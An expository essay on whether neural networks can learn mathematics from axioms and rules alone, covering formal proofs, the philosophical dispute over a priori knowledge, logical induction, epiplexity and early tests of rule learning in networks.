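# Can neural networks learn mathematics from axioms and rules, without experience?

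## Axioms, proofs, training data and three meanings of "experience"

Mathematicians prove theorems by deriving them step by step from axioms, which are statements that a formal system accepts without proof. Neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, learn from examples. They start with random settings, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the data. Since the late 1980s, researchers have asked whether neural networks can learn to reason mathematically and what material they need to do so.

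In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019), Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind wrote that people learn to solve mathematics problems by "inferring, learning, and exploiting laws, axioms, and symbol manipulation rules", rather than "primarily on the back of experience and evidence".

In ordinary training, a neural network is given many questions with their answers, or a lot of text, rather than the laws of arithmetic. Whatever it can do afterwards comes from regularities in that material. If mathematical skill comes from rules and the network is only given examples, a network that answers correctly may have learned something other than the mathematics.

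But the claim is weaker than it first appears. The word "primarily" leaves some role for experience, and a person who infers a rule has to infer it from something, usually a teacher's worked examples. The paper also uses "experience" in two ways. The claim pairs it with evidence, as philosophers do when they contrast mathematics with the natural sciences. A few lines later, Saxton and colleagues write that deep networks generalise poorly beyond "the environments they have experienced", where it means training data.

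### A formal proof in five steps

In logic, working from axioms and rules means constructing a formal proof. A formal proof is a finite sequence of statements, where each statement is either an axiom or can be derived from earlier statements by an inference rule. The mathematician David Hilbert gave essentially this definition about a hundred years ago, as Nesterov recounts in *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026).

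A very small system of this type covers propositional logic, the logic of whole statements joined by words such as "if" and "not". Write A → B for "if A then B" and ¬A for "not A". The axioms are:

- Axiom 1: A → (B → A)
- Axiom 2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
- Axiom 3: (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)

Axiom 1 means that if A holds, it still holds when B is also assumed. Axiom 2 distributes "if A" over an implication, and axiom 3 reverses an implication between negations and removes the negations. The letters stand for any formulas, so each axiom is a template with infinitely many instances. The only inference rule is modus ponens, which derives Y from X and X → Y.

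Now take the statement A → A, "if A then A". Nobody doubts it, but it is not an instance of any of the three axioms, so the system needs a proof. Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, set up such proofs as operations on a stack, a pile of formulas that grows and shrinks at the top. There are four possible actions. Three of them put an axiom on the pile. The fourth applies modus ponens to the top two formulas and replaces both with the result. Five actions are enough for A → A:

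| Line | Action | Formula placed on the stack | How it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Axiom 1 | A → (A → A) | A in place of B |
| 2 | Axiom 1 | A → ((A → A) → A) | A → A in place of B |
| 3 | Axiom 2 | (A → ((A → A) → A)) → ((A → (A → A)) → (A → A)) | A → A in place of B, A in place of C |
| 4 | Modus ponens | (A → (A → A)) → (A → A) | from lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | Modus ponens | A → A | from lines 1 and 4 |

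The proof is oddly hard to think of, though each line is easy to verify. It goes through a formula several times as long as its goal, and nothing in "if A then A" suggests using that formula. Students usually meet the proof in a textbook. Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem idALT*, an entry in a large computer-checked library, lists four logic books that contain the same proof step for step. A slightly more general version, Metamath Proof Explorer's *adh-minim-idALT*, keeps a second letter where the textbooks repeat the first. Its shorthand is DD211, where the digits stand for axioms and each D for a use of modus ponens. This shorthand is the entire proof, because a program can work out the substitutions.

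A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a formal proof. For the table above, it would compare lines 1 to 3 with the axiom templates, then confirm that lines 4 and 5 follow from earlier lines by modus ponens. These checks don't depend on what A means. The checker in Lean, a language in which mathematicians write formal proofs, works the same way with a much richer set of rules. Once the proof of A → A passes, the statement can go into a lemma library, a store of proved statements that later proofs may use as single steps. A conjecture is an unproved statement that someone puts forward without knowing whether it is true.

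Logicians have long known that these three axioms and modus ponens suffice for propositional logic. The system is sound, meaning that it proves only formulas that are true whatever their letters stand for, and complete, meaning that it proves all of them. But knowing that a proof exists doesn't help in finding it, just as knowing which chess moves are legal doesn't show which are good. As Ota and colleagues point out, deciding whether a propositional formula is valid is a coNP-complete problem. Computer scientists know no method for solving such problems that is fast in every case, and some valid formulas may have no short proof.

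Mathematicians rarely write like this. Nesterov, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, knows of nobody who has tried to submit an article with proofs strictly in Hilbert's form. Published proofs skip steps and rely on the reader to fill them in. Mathematical prose used as training data therefore looks quite different from the table above.

### What training does to a network

A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, the network turns an input into an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions, the weights encode patterns that nobody wrote in by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software.

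The procedure lowers the error by any available means. Suppose every long formula in a training set were provable and every short one were not. A network could then score perfectly by measuring length. A feature that predicts the right answer in the training data without the reasoning being carried out is called a statistical shortcut. Researchers look for shortcuts by testing extrapolation, which means solving problems that are longer, larger or more deeply nested than any in training. Someone who has learned to add can add longer numbers, given time and paper, and a network that has learned the rule should be able to do the same.

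A language model is a network that predicts text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the ones before. The idea is older than neural networks. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces it to the mathematician Andrei Markov and then to Claude Shannon, whose version used a look-up table of which characters tend to follow which. For a text with tokens x₁, …, x_T, training lowers the quantity

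−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})],

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that really came next. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, this is the same as making the training text as probable as possible under the model. If the text reads "7 + 5 = 12" and the model gave "12" a probability of 0.5, the penalty for that token is about 0.69 (in natural logarithms). At 0.9 it falls to about 0.11.

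Training raises the probability of whatever comes next in the text, whether or not it is true. If the text had read "7 + 5 = 13", the same procedure would have raised the probability of "13". A language model trained this way gets arithmetic right because most of the sums people write down are correct, and because a model that can compute them predicts the text better than one that cannot.

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) calls this material "passive data" and says it generally leaves out the intermediate steps of reasoning. For example, a textbook prints the finished argument without the author's failed attempts.

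In reinforcement learning, the system instead tries actions, and those that earn a reward become more likely. In mathematics the reward can come from a proof checker or from a comparison with a known final answer. Nobody needs to have written out the solution beforehand, as long as there is a way to recognise success. Developers now use this method to train language models to write a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that come before the answer. A weakness of the method is that it has no success to reinforce if every attempt fails.

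### What "without experience" could mean

Philosophers who say that mathematics does not depend on experience mostly have world evidence in mind, meaning observations of the physical world. Moser (2011), in *A priori*, gives mathematical truths as the standard example of what people can know without evidence from the senses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori* contrasts "it is raining outside", which a person has to justify by appeal to the weather, with "seven plus five equals twelve", which a person can apparently justify by thinking about it. Philosophers don't agree on what counts as experience, however, and many would include memory and introspection as well as the senses. They also make an exception for the experience needed to learn the language. This exception causes no trouble for people, but it is hard to apply to a language model, because the model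 learns both language and mathematics by reading text.

Under this meaning, the question is whether a network can learn mathematics without observing the physical world, and the answer is fairly plainly yes. The agent that Ota and colleagues trained in the three-axiom system proves theorems, and its only input has been formulas. Whether human mathematics ultimately rests on evidence from the world is a separate, much older dispute about what justifies a mathematical belief. The table above justifies A → A equally well whether a logician, a network or a random process produced it. The argument about networks is over how they acquire the skill of producing such tables.

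The second meaning of "experience" is human data, which includes text, problems and proofs made by people. The question is then whether a network could learn to prove theorems without any human data. Most successful systems were trained on a lot of it. Ota and colleagues list mathematical prose and code, libraries of formal theorems, and human-written problems, and they note that even large collections of synthetic training data often start from problems that people wrote. This meaning is also linked to the philosophers' meaning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who believes that a cube has six sides only because a reliable person said so holds that belief on the basis of experience. A network that reproduces a theorem from its training text seems to be in much the same position.

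Doing without human data is a matter of degree. Ota and colleagues came about as close as possible by giving their agent no theorem library, proofs, prose or practice problems, but people still chose the axioms and designed the network. Saxton and colleagues' work is a borderline case. They trained their networks on millions of questions generated by a program, but people wrote the program and took most of its topics from a school curriculum, and the networks produced none of the questions themselves.

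Self-generated data consists of the statements, attempts and proofs that a system produces and then trains on. Many reinforcement-learning researchers mean this by "experience". In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) define it as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. They contrast it with human data, which in their view is running out and cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that giving an AI what humans already know "doesn't really answer the deepest question", which is how it can learn for itself.

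Silver and Sutton's main mathematical example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more with the help of a proof checker. They present it as a triumph of learning from experience. A reader with the 2019 sentence in mind could describe the same system as getting its results from axioms and symbol manipulation rules, without experience or evidence. Both descriptions are accurate because they use "experience" to mean different things. Silver and Sutton concede in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites, because a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience.

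On this third meaning, one can ask whether practice under the rules can replace what people have written, and also whether a network could manage without practice. A network with neither human data nor practice has only random weights, so its preferences among the available actions are arbitrary and it can find a proof in the three-axiom system only by chance. With four actions there are 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of length five, and exactly one of them ends in A → A itself rather than a special case of it, so the network could find that proof by luck. There are about 3 × 10²³ sequences of 39 actions, although most of them fail because modus ponens has no suitable formulas to apply to.

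Systematic enumeration does better than random choice, up to a point. *Application for a Computing Time Project on the RWTH Compute Cluster* (Discher, 2024) reports an exhaustive search of the same system. The search had reached proofs of 39 steps, counted as in the table above, and its database took up 481 gigabytes. Wernhard (2026) took 1,374 theorems from the Metamath library, again with these axioms, and found 554 of them easy to reach by generating proofs without aiming at a particular theorem. Two further techniques reached 180 more, bringing the total to around half. That is a respectable result for methods with no training, but these are elementary theorems of propositional logic, which is close to the simplest mathematics, and the number of candidates multiplies with every added step.

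To get much further, a network needs a way to tell promising steps from useless ones. The axioms do not provide one, so it has to come from what people have made or from the network's own attempts. Even Ota and colleagues' agent begins with random actions, and its training starts from the theorems those actions happen to reach.

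## Is mathematics learned from evidence? The philosophical dispute and the theory of limited reasoners

Long before neural networks existed, philosophers disagreed about whether people know mathematics independently of experience or generalise it from experience. Later writers distinguished the proof of a theorem from the search for a proof. Since 1950, statisticians and logicians have also raised the technical problem that, under the standard theory of learning from evidence, an agent has nothing to learn from a proof.

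### Kant, Mill and Frege

In the 1780s, Immanuel Kant called a judgment a priori if its justification does not rest on experience, and synthetic if it adds something to the concept it is about. "All bachelors are unmarried" is a priori but adds nothing, since the concept of a bachelor already includes being unmarried. Kant thought that mathematical judgments are both a priori and synthetic, so that mathematicians extend their knowledge without observing anything. Dalrymple-Fraser quotes his praise of mathematics as "the most splendid example of the successful extension of pure reason". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Philosophy of Mathematics*, this view shaped his broader question of how synthetic a priori judgments are possible.

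Sider's *Kant* illustrates the problem using the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. In a triangle ABC, a line drawn through C parallel to AB forms two angles beside the angle at C, equal to the angles at A and B. The three angles at C make a straight line, so they add up to 180 degrees. The proof uses one drawn or imagined triangle, but its conclusion applies to all triangles. Kant explained this by saying that the mind contributes part of the structure of the world as people experience it, and that people can know the rules of that contribution in advance.

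Kant did not equate a priori knowledge with derivation from axioms. *Notes to Kant's Philosophy of Mathematics* (Shabel, 2021) explains that Kant denied that arithmetic has axioms in the way geometry does, because a statement such as 7 + 5 = 12 concerns particular numbers. Giuseppe Peano published the now standard axioms for the natural numbers in 1889, 85 years after Kant's death.

John Stuart Mill took the opposite view in *A System of Logic* (1843), arguing that arithmetic generalises from experience with collections of things. People see three pebbles, separate them into a pair and a single pebble, and find that they can always do this. On this view, the laws of arithmetic are very well confirmed laws of nature.

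Gottlob Frege attacked Mill's account in 1884. He asked what observed fact could underlie the number 777,864. He also thought that Mill had confused arithmetic with its applications. A litre of water and a litre of alcohol make less than two litres of mixture, but this doesn't show that one plus one is less than two. Frege held that arithmetic follows from logic and definitions alone, without observation or Kant's inner pictures.

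Frege denied that this made mathematics a game with symbols. *Is mathematics like a game?* (Landsman and Singh, 2023) recounts his argument that mathematical statements express thoughts that can be true, whereas the rules of a game are arbitrary. David Hilbert disagreed with him by letter in 1900. He held that the axioms define the concepts that occur in them, so nobody needs to know beforehand what a point or a number is. Landsman and Singh go further and hold that the only truth in mathematics is that a given sentence is a theorem of a given system. Hilbert's position suits a machine best, because it requires nothing beyond the rules. But neither Frege nor Hilbert was trying to explain how people find proofs.

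### Testing cases and guessing

Mathematicians looking for a proof behave rather like Mill's observers. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, credit the mathematician George Pólya as one of the first to study this plausible reasoning explicitly. For example, a mathematician might try small cases of two claims, that every positive whole number is a sum of three squares and that every one is a sum of four (0 counts as a square). The three-square claim holds for 1 to 6 (6 = 4 + 1 + 1, for instance) but fails for 7. The four-square claim holds for every number anyone tries, which makes it believable but doesn't prove it. Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved it in the eighteenth century.

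Carl Friedrich Gauss worked in the same way on the prime numbers. He counted them in large tables and noticed that near a large number X roughly one number in log X is prime, or about one in 14 near a million. Asvin G. (2025) uses this case in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* to argue that mathematics is in an important sense an experimental science whose experiments are computations. The tables could also mislead. A refined version of Gauss's estimate is slightly too high in every one of them, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low infinitely often.

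In Asvin G.'s model, a mathematician holds many connected beliefs of varying strength. She looks for a side question whose answer would change her confidence in the main conjecture, tries to answer it, and adjusts her beliefs. Sometimes no side question helps until she finds a new concept. For example, suppose she wants to know whether dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. One failed arrangement is almost no evidence about the millions of others. Colouring the board shows that no arrangement works, because every domino covers one square of each colour, but the missing corners share a colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

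Imre Lakatos argued in *Proofs and Refutations* that definitions also change under this kind of pressure. His main example was Euler's formula for solids, by which corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A picture frame with mitred joints gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, and mathematicians responded partly by revising what they meant by a polyhedron. DeDeo (2023) argues in *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* that mathematicians also learn from mistakes. They form mental models of the objects they study, use the models to predict what will be true, and correct them when a prediction fails. A proof assistant like Lean rejects an unjustified step at once, even when a person might have learned from the error.

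Pólya and Lakatos can therefore accept that a finished proof does not depend on observation, while holding that people find proofs by guessing and testing. Research on children supports a similar division. Keren (2021), in *The Role of General Intelligence in Mathematical Reasoning*, points out that people see that Peano's axiom that two numbers with equal successors are equal is true because they already have some grasp of the natural numbers, rather than first learning about the numbers from such statements. Keren quotes the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who concludes that "our brain does not rely on axioms".

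Dehaene attributes this grasp to an innate sense of number. One sign of it is that people find 69 and 71 harder to compare than 61 and 69, although only 69 and 71 differ in their first digit. The psychologist Susan Carey gives learning a larger role. In her account, children first learn symbols they only partly understand, along with the relations between them, and fill in the meaning later. A child may recite "one, two, three, four" before knowing how many things "four" refers to. Psychologists have not settled how much is innate. On either account people come to the axioms last, but a different kind of learner might still manage to start from them.

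### Why a coherent agent cannot learn a theorem

If testing cases gives evidence for a conjecture, there should be a way to calculate how much. The standard theory of evidence is Bayesian probability. An agent gives every statement a probability, revises these probabilities as observations come in, and is coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Suppose that axioms A entail a theorem T. There is then no possible situation in which A is true and T is false, so

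P(A and T) = P(A), and therefore P(T | A) = P(A and T) / P(A) = 1.

No further evidence E can change this, because P(T | A and E) is also 1 whenever A and E together have a probability above zero. An agent that is certain of the axioms is already certain of every theorem, so it cannot become more confident by checking special cases or even by reading a proof.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the problem with the 87,653rd digit of π. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", because the first statement cannot be true while the second is false. A coherent agent must be at least as sure of an implied statement as of the statement that implies it, so it must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that one plus one is two. An ordinary person who has not computed the digit would put the probability of a 7 at about 10 per cent, which is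 an error under the theory.

Philosophers call this demand logical omniscience. The usual argument for coherence also leads to it. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money in every possible situation, and a reasoner whose probabilities break the laws will accept one. Suppose someone sells a bet on the digit for 10 cents, promising to pay a dollar if it is a 7. If it is a 7, the seller loses money in every possible situation, because the digits of π are the same in all of them. The bookmaker only needs to have computed the digit when the seller has not. The statistician Leonard Savage complained that the theory would require people to compute a remote digit of π before betting on it, even when the computation costs more than the prize. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012), a reprint of a 1967 essay, starts from this complaint.

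The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited powers. Hacking proposed another. Roughly, a person has to respect a logical relation only once she knows about it. Until she has proved that A implies B, she may be surer of A than of B. This is an improvement because it permits ignorance about π. But as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, it does not tell her which probability to assign before she has a proof, which is when a mathematician needs one.

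### The scandal of deduction

The same difficulty appears when one asks how much information a proof conveys. A common measure of the information in a statement s is −log₂ P(s). Learning that a fair coin landed heads conveys one bit, while a logical truth has probability 1 and conveys none. A conclusion follows from premises exactly when "if the premises, then the conclusion" is a logical truth, so by this measure a valid inference never adds information. In 1973 the logician Jaakko Hintikka called this a scandal of deduction, as D'Agostino and Floridi (2008) recount in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*. If deduction yields nothing new, it is hard to see what mathematicians learn by proving theorems.

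Carl Hempel had accepted the consequence in 1945. He thought that a theorem merely restates part of what the axioms assert, although it may be psychologically new to the reader. Michael Dummett thought this was nonsense, because anyone who accepted some axioms would then know all of their theorems. Hintikka's own solution was to distinguish depth information from surface information. Depth information corresponds to the standard measure, and deduction leaves it unchanged. A reasoner can actually compute surface information, and deduction can increase it.

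In Hintikka's scheme, however, surface information grows only when an argument introduces new individuals. Propositional logic has no individuals, so he counted all of it as uninformative, including the five-line proof of A → A. D'Agostino and Floridi object that propositional logic is trivial only in principle, since a truth table for a formula with 100 letters has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. They measure the depth of an inference by how often a reasoner must temporarily assume something not given in the premises. For example, to derive B from "if A then B" and "if not A then B", a reasoner first assumes A and then assumes not A, neither of which is given, and finds that B follows each time.

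This seems to locate the problem correctly, since deduction is informative to anyone for whom computation takes time. That still leaves open what such a reasoner should believe before the computation is finished.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed an answer in 2016 that treats probabilities as prices. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 50 per cent, anyone can buy or sell its share for 50 cents. A slow deductive process keeps adding proved statements to a list. Traders are programs that place orders based on each day's prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, where "efficiently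 computable" means that the trader's orders for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n.

The criterion keeps the idea behind the Dutch book but limits the computing power of the bookmaker, here called a trader, who can therefore no longer win simply by being logically omniscient.

Their standard example is the statement "the nth digit of π is a 7", which assumes that late digits are hard to predict. Known methods can compute the nth digit in polynomial time, so a cleaner version makes the statement for day n about digit number 10ⁿ. Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing these statements at 30 cents. A trader can sell one share, wait for the deductive process to reach the digit, and then sell another. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, the trader pays out 10 cents a share on average and keeps 20, so the total profit grows without limit. If the price stays at 5 cents, a trader who buys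 makes an average of 5 cents a share. Only prices that settle near 10 cents prevent such profits, so a reasoner that meets the criterion has to learn to give each statement a probability of about 10 per cent. When the deductive process computes a particular digit, the price of its statement moves towards $0 or $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet this criterion. For any one trader, the program can find prices at which that trader would not trade. Each day it combines more traders into one large trader and sets prices at which the large trader would not trade. A program that meets the criterion has many of the properties that Good, Savage and others had asked for. Its prices converge, for instance, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying whenever a price dipped and selling whenever it rose.

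Provability induction, as Garrabrant and colleagues call it, is the property most relevant to learning. If a quick program generates a sequence of statements that are all theorems, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches one dollar as n grows, even if the deductive process won't prove that statement until much later. They compare this to G. H. Hardy's trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced correct formulas without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had good reason to believe the next one before he could prove it.

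So there is a consistent theory in which a reasoner learns mathematics from evidence that consists entirely of the results of computation. The theory is much less useful as a model of how to build such a reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently, it does not choose what to think about, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. There is also a limit to what a reasoner can learn from examples. No computable procedure can become certain of every true statement about all numbers as it checks more and more of them, and also have logically consistent beliefs in the limit.

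### AlphaZero and the information in a set of rules

The same problem arises in the smaller domain of games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, started with the rules and random weights. It used no human games and learned by playing against itself until it was stronger than any person. Yet the rules of chess determine which moves are best, because a game must end after finitely many moves and one could in principle work backwards from all the final positions. A logically omniscient agent would therefore play perfectly as soon as it had read the rules.

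AlphaZero's learning cycle resembles the one Asvin G. describes for its predecessor AlphaGo. A network assigns probabilities to the possible moves in a position, and a search program uses them to decide which continuations to explore. The results of search and play become training data, which improves the network's probabilities so that the next search wastes less time. The rules stay the same, and only the probabilities assigned to legal moves change.

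The two standard theories of information describe poorly what the network acquired. Claude Shannon's entropy H measures how unpredictable a source is, and a deterministic computation f cannot increase it: H(f(X)) ≤ H(X). The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Applying f can increase this length by at most about the length of the shortest program for f: K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, where c is a constant. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's training algorithm are both short. By these measures, the trained network contains almost no information beyond them, even though it takes up megabytes.

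Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, blame the assumption that the observer has unlimited time to compute. They define a quantity, epiplexity, for observers with a time limit T. Let X be the data, and let 𝒫_T be the set of programs that can compute the probability of any possible dataset, and draw samples, within T steps. Write |P| for the length of program P in bits. The best program is

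P* = the P in 𝒫_T that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where E is the average over the data. The first term is the cost of writing down the model, and the second is the cost of whatever the model fails to predict. The epiplexity is S_T(X) = |P*|, the length of the best model. The time-bounded entropy is H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the part that still looks random to this observer.

A long string of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no model predicts it better than "all strings are equally likely", which takes few bits to write down. A string that repeats 01 forever has low entropy and low epiplexity. Epiplexity is high when lengthening the model continues to improve predictions enough to justify the extra length. Finzi and colleagues estimate it by training neural networks. One rough estimate is the area between a network's error curve during training and its final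 error, which is large if the network keeps improving for a long time.

They tested this on cellular automata, rows of cells that are either on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first:

| Rule | Training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
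|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model soon predicts almost perfectly | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model makes no progress | High | Almost none |
| 54 | The model improves slowly and steadily | Medium | High |

Each rule is a table with eight entries, so the three programs are almost the same length. Computing from a short set of rules can therefore produce plenty of structure or none for a limited learner, and the length of the rules does not show which.

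This resolves the puzzle about AlphaZero reasonably well. An observer with enough time could store only the rules and rerun all the training whenever it needed a move, but one without that time has to store the results, which take up space. Asvin G. offers a compatible explanation from the mathematician's side. When a calculation raises a mathematician's confidence in a conjecture from 50 to 95 per cent, the uncertainty was in her belief, not in the calculation, and it falls by about 0.7 bits.

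Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, and doesn't guarantee that the structure helps with a different task. A network could learn a lot of structure from one family of formulas and be no better at proving theorems about another. The theory is also less developed than the experiments. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they prove that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, but this lower bound grows far more slowly than the epiplexity they see in natural data.

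### Why having the axioms is not enough

Mathematics is much larger than chess. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, show how quickly theorems multiply with what they call a silly example. Start with k true statements and a single rule, which joins any two statements with "and". At each step, apply the rule to all pairs from the step before. Ignoring small corrections for repeated pairs, the number of statements goes from k to k², then to k⁴ and k⁸, and after j steps it is k^(2^j). With ten statements at the start:

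| Steps | New theorems | Starting statements joined in each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 4 |
| 3 | 10⁸ | 8 |
| 5 | 10³² | 32 |
| 7 | 10¹²⁸ | 128 |

Starting from ten statements, seven steps produce more theorems than there are atoms in the observable universe. Every one is true and has a short proof, but none is worth knowing, because each only repeats the original statements. Barkeshli and colleagues describe human mathematics as a small ribbon within the set of everything provable, and doubt that anyone could find it by generating theorems in order.

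Aiming at one particular theorem helps, but the search is still too long. Asvin G. counts 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ paths for a ten-step proof with a hundred options at each step, and a computer checking a billion paths a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all.

The obstacle is stricter in first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists" to propositional logic. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order statement, whether it is provable. It follows that no computable function of a provable statement's length can bound the length of its shortest proof. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every provable statement of n symbols had a proof of at most f(n) symbols. A program could then compute f(n) and run a proof checker on every string up to that length. If no string passed, the statement would have no proof. The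 program would therefore decide provability for every statement, which contradicts Church and Turing's result, so no such f exists.

The axioms are still enough in the sense that an exhaustive search will eventually find a proof if one exists. But when a search has run for a year without success, there is no general way to tell whether it will find a proof in another minute, in a billion years or never. Using probabilities doesn't solve this problem because, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), no computable probability distribution can be consistent with a sufficiently rich theory. A reasoner that has to stop at some point must therefore work with partly wrong beliefs and needs some way of improving them.

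### Whether learning to search is learning from experience

A limited reasoner therefore has to learn where to look, and it can learn this from its own attempts. DeDeo recounts that the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh has imagined an "AlephZero" that would learn mathematics from the rules of deduction, as AlphaZero learned Go from the rules of the game. Researchers built several systems of roughly this kind between 2024 and 2026.

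There is a good case for calling this experience. The reasoner cannot foresee how a trial will turn out, and it revises its expectations when they prove wrong. A statistician could analyse a record of 10,000 proof attempts much as she would a medical trial, asking in both cases whether the sample is typical and whether a pattern will continue.

The case against counting proof attempts as evidence is that their outcomes could not have been different. A drug trial helps distinguish possible worlds in which the drug works from ones in which it doesn't, but a failed proof attempt rules out no possible world. A reasoner with unlimited time would learn nothing from it, and it does not appear in the proof that eventually succeeds. Kant would probably not have been troubled, since he allowed that all knowledge begins with experience but denied that all of it is based on experience.

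Proof attempts are self-generated data, so they count as experience in Silver and Sutton's sense, but they contain no evidence about the world, unless one counts the need to trust a memory or a computer. In 2019, the DeepMind researchers contrasted exploiting axioms with relying on evidence. That contrast applies to what makes a theorem true, but not to how a person or a machine with limited time finds the proof.

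## 1988 to 2019: whether a network can learn a rule, and the first tests on generated mathematics

An inference rule such as modus ponens applies to every formula of the right shape, including formulas that nobody has written down. A learner that sees only examples must generalize from a finite number of cases to all of them. In the late 1980s, when neural networks were becoming popular as models of the mind, critics argued that networks could not do this in the way people do. By 2019, researchers could test networks' ability to generalize on millions of mathematics problems.

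### The systematicity argument

Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, called this property systematicity and contrasted it with learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist can memorise one phrase without knowing how to say anything else, because each entry in the book is independent of the others.

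Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by saying that sentences have parts. Someone who knows that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and that "loves" goes between two noun phrases, can understand "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John" and "John loves John". Thought is systematic in the same way, so they concluded that thoughts must also have parts, and that thinking must consist of operations that depend on how those parts fit together.

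The networks of the time had no such parts. One unit might stand for "A and B" and another for "A". Training can strengthen the connection between them until the first unit switches on the second, and the network then infers A from "A and B". But the connection grows because those two units were active together during training, and it doesn't affect whether the network infers C from "C and D". A logician's rule covers both cases because it applies to anything of the form "S and T". Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore wrote that connectionism, the network approach to the mind, treats learning as "basically a sort of statistical modeling".

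They allowed that a network could run a symbol system, as a computer's circuits do. The symbol system would then explain the thinking, and the network would explain only how the brain runs it.

The argument establishes that neural networks are not automatically systematic. It doesn't settle whether training can make them systematic, which depends on how training changes the weights.

### A network that copies even numbers

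In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), the psychologist Gary Marcus tested a network on a very simple task, copying a binary number, so that 0110 gives 0110 and 1010 gives 1010. People who see a few such examples say that 1111 should give 1111, even if every example ended in 0. Marcus's network had ten input units, ten hidden units and ten output units. When he trained it on all 1,024 ten-digit binary numbers, it learned to copy them. When he trained it only on the even numbers, which all end in 0, it answered ten ones with nine ones followed by a zero. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples or the number of hidden units and layers made no difference.

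The cause is the formula that adjusts the weights. For the connection from a unit a to an output unit j, it is

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activation of a,

error signal = (target − output) × output × (1 − output),

where the target and the output are those of unit j. The last digit then goes through training as follows:

1. The last input unit is 0 in every example. Its activation is a factor in every change to the weights that lead out of it, so all these changes are 0 and the weights keep their random starting values.
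2. The last output unit has a target of 0 in every example. Suppose its output starts at 0.6. The error signal is (0 − 0.6) × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.144. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a hidden unit at 0.8, the weight between them falls by about 0.058.
3. Later examples push the output in the same direction, because it is always above its target. The changes shrink as the output approaches 0, and the unit ends up giving 0 whatever the input.
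4. Meanwhile the other nine output units learn to copy their digits. The formula for the last unit contains only its own target and output, so what the others have learned does not carry over.
5. In the test, the last input unit switches on for the first time. Its outgoing weights are still random, and the last output unit stays near 0.

The output units share their hidden units, but Marcus argues that this is not enough, because each output unit still has to learn separately how to use them. Broader experience did not help either. He trained a network to copy all the numbers, including odd ones, and then taught it to reverse the digits using only even numbers, but it did not extend the reversal to odd numbers.

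The network's answer is not a mathematical error. No training example has a 1 in the last place, so the rule "copy even numbers and subtract 1 from odd ones" fits the data exactly as well as "copy". People prefer copying because they assume all the columns work alike.

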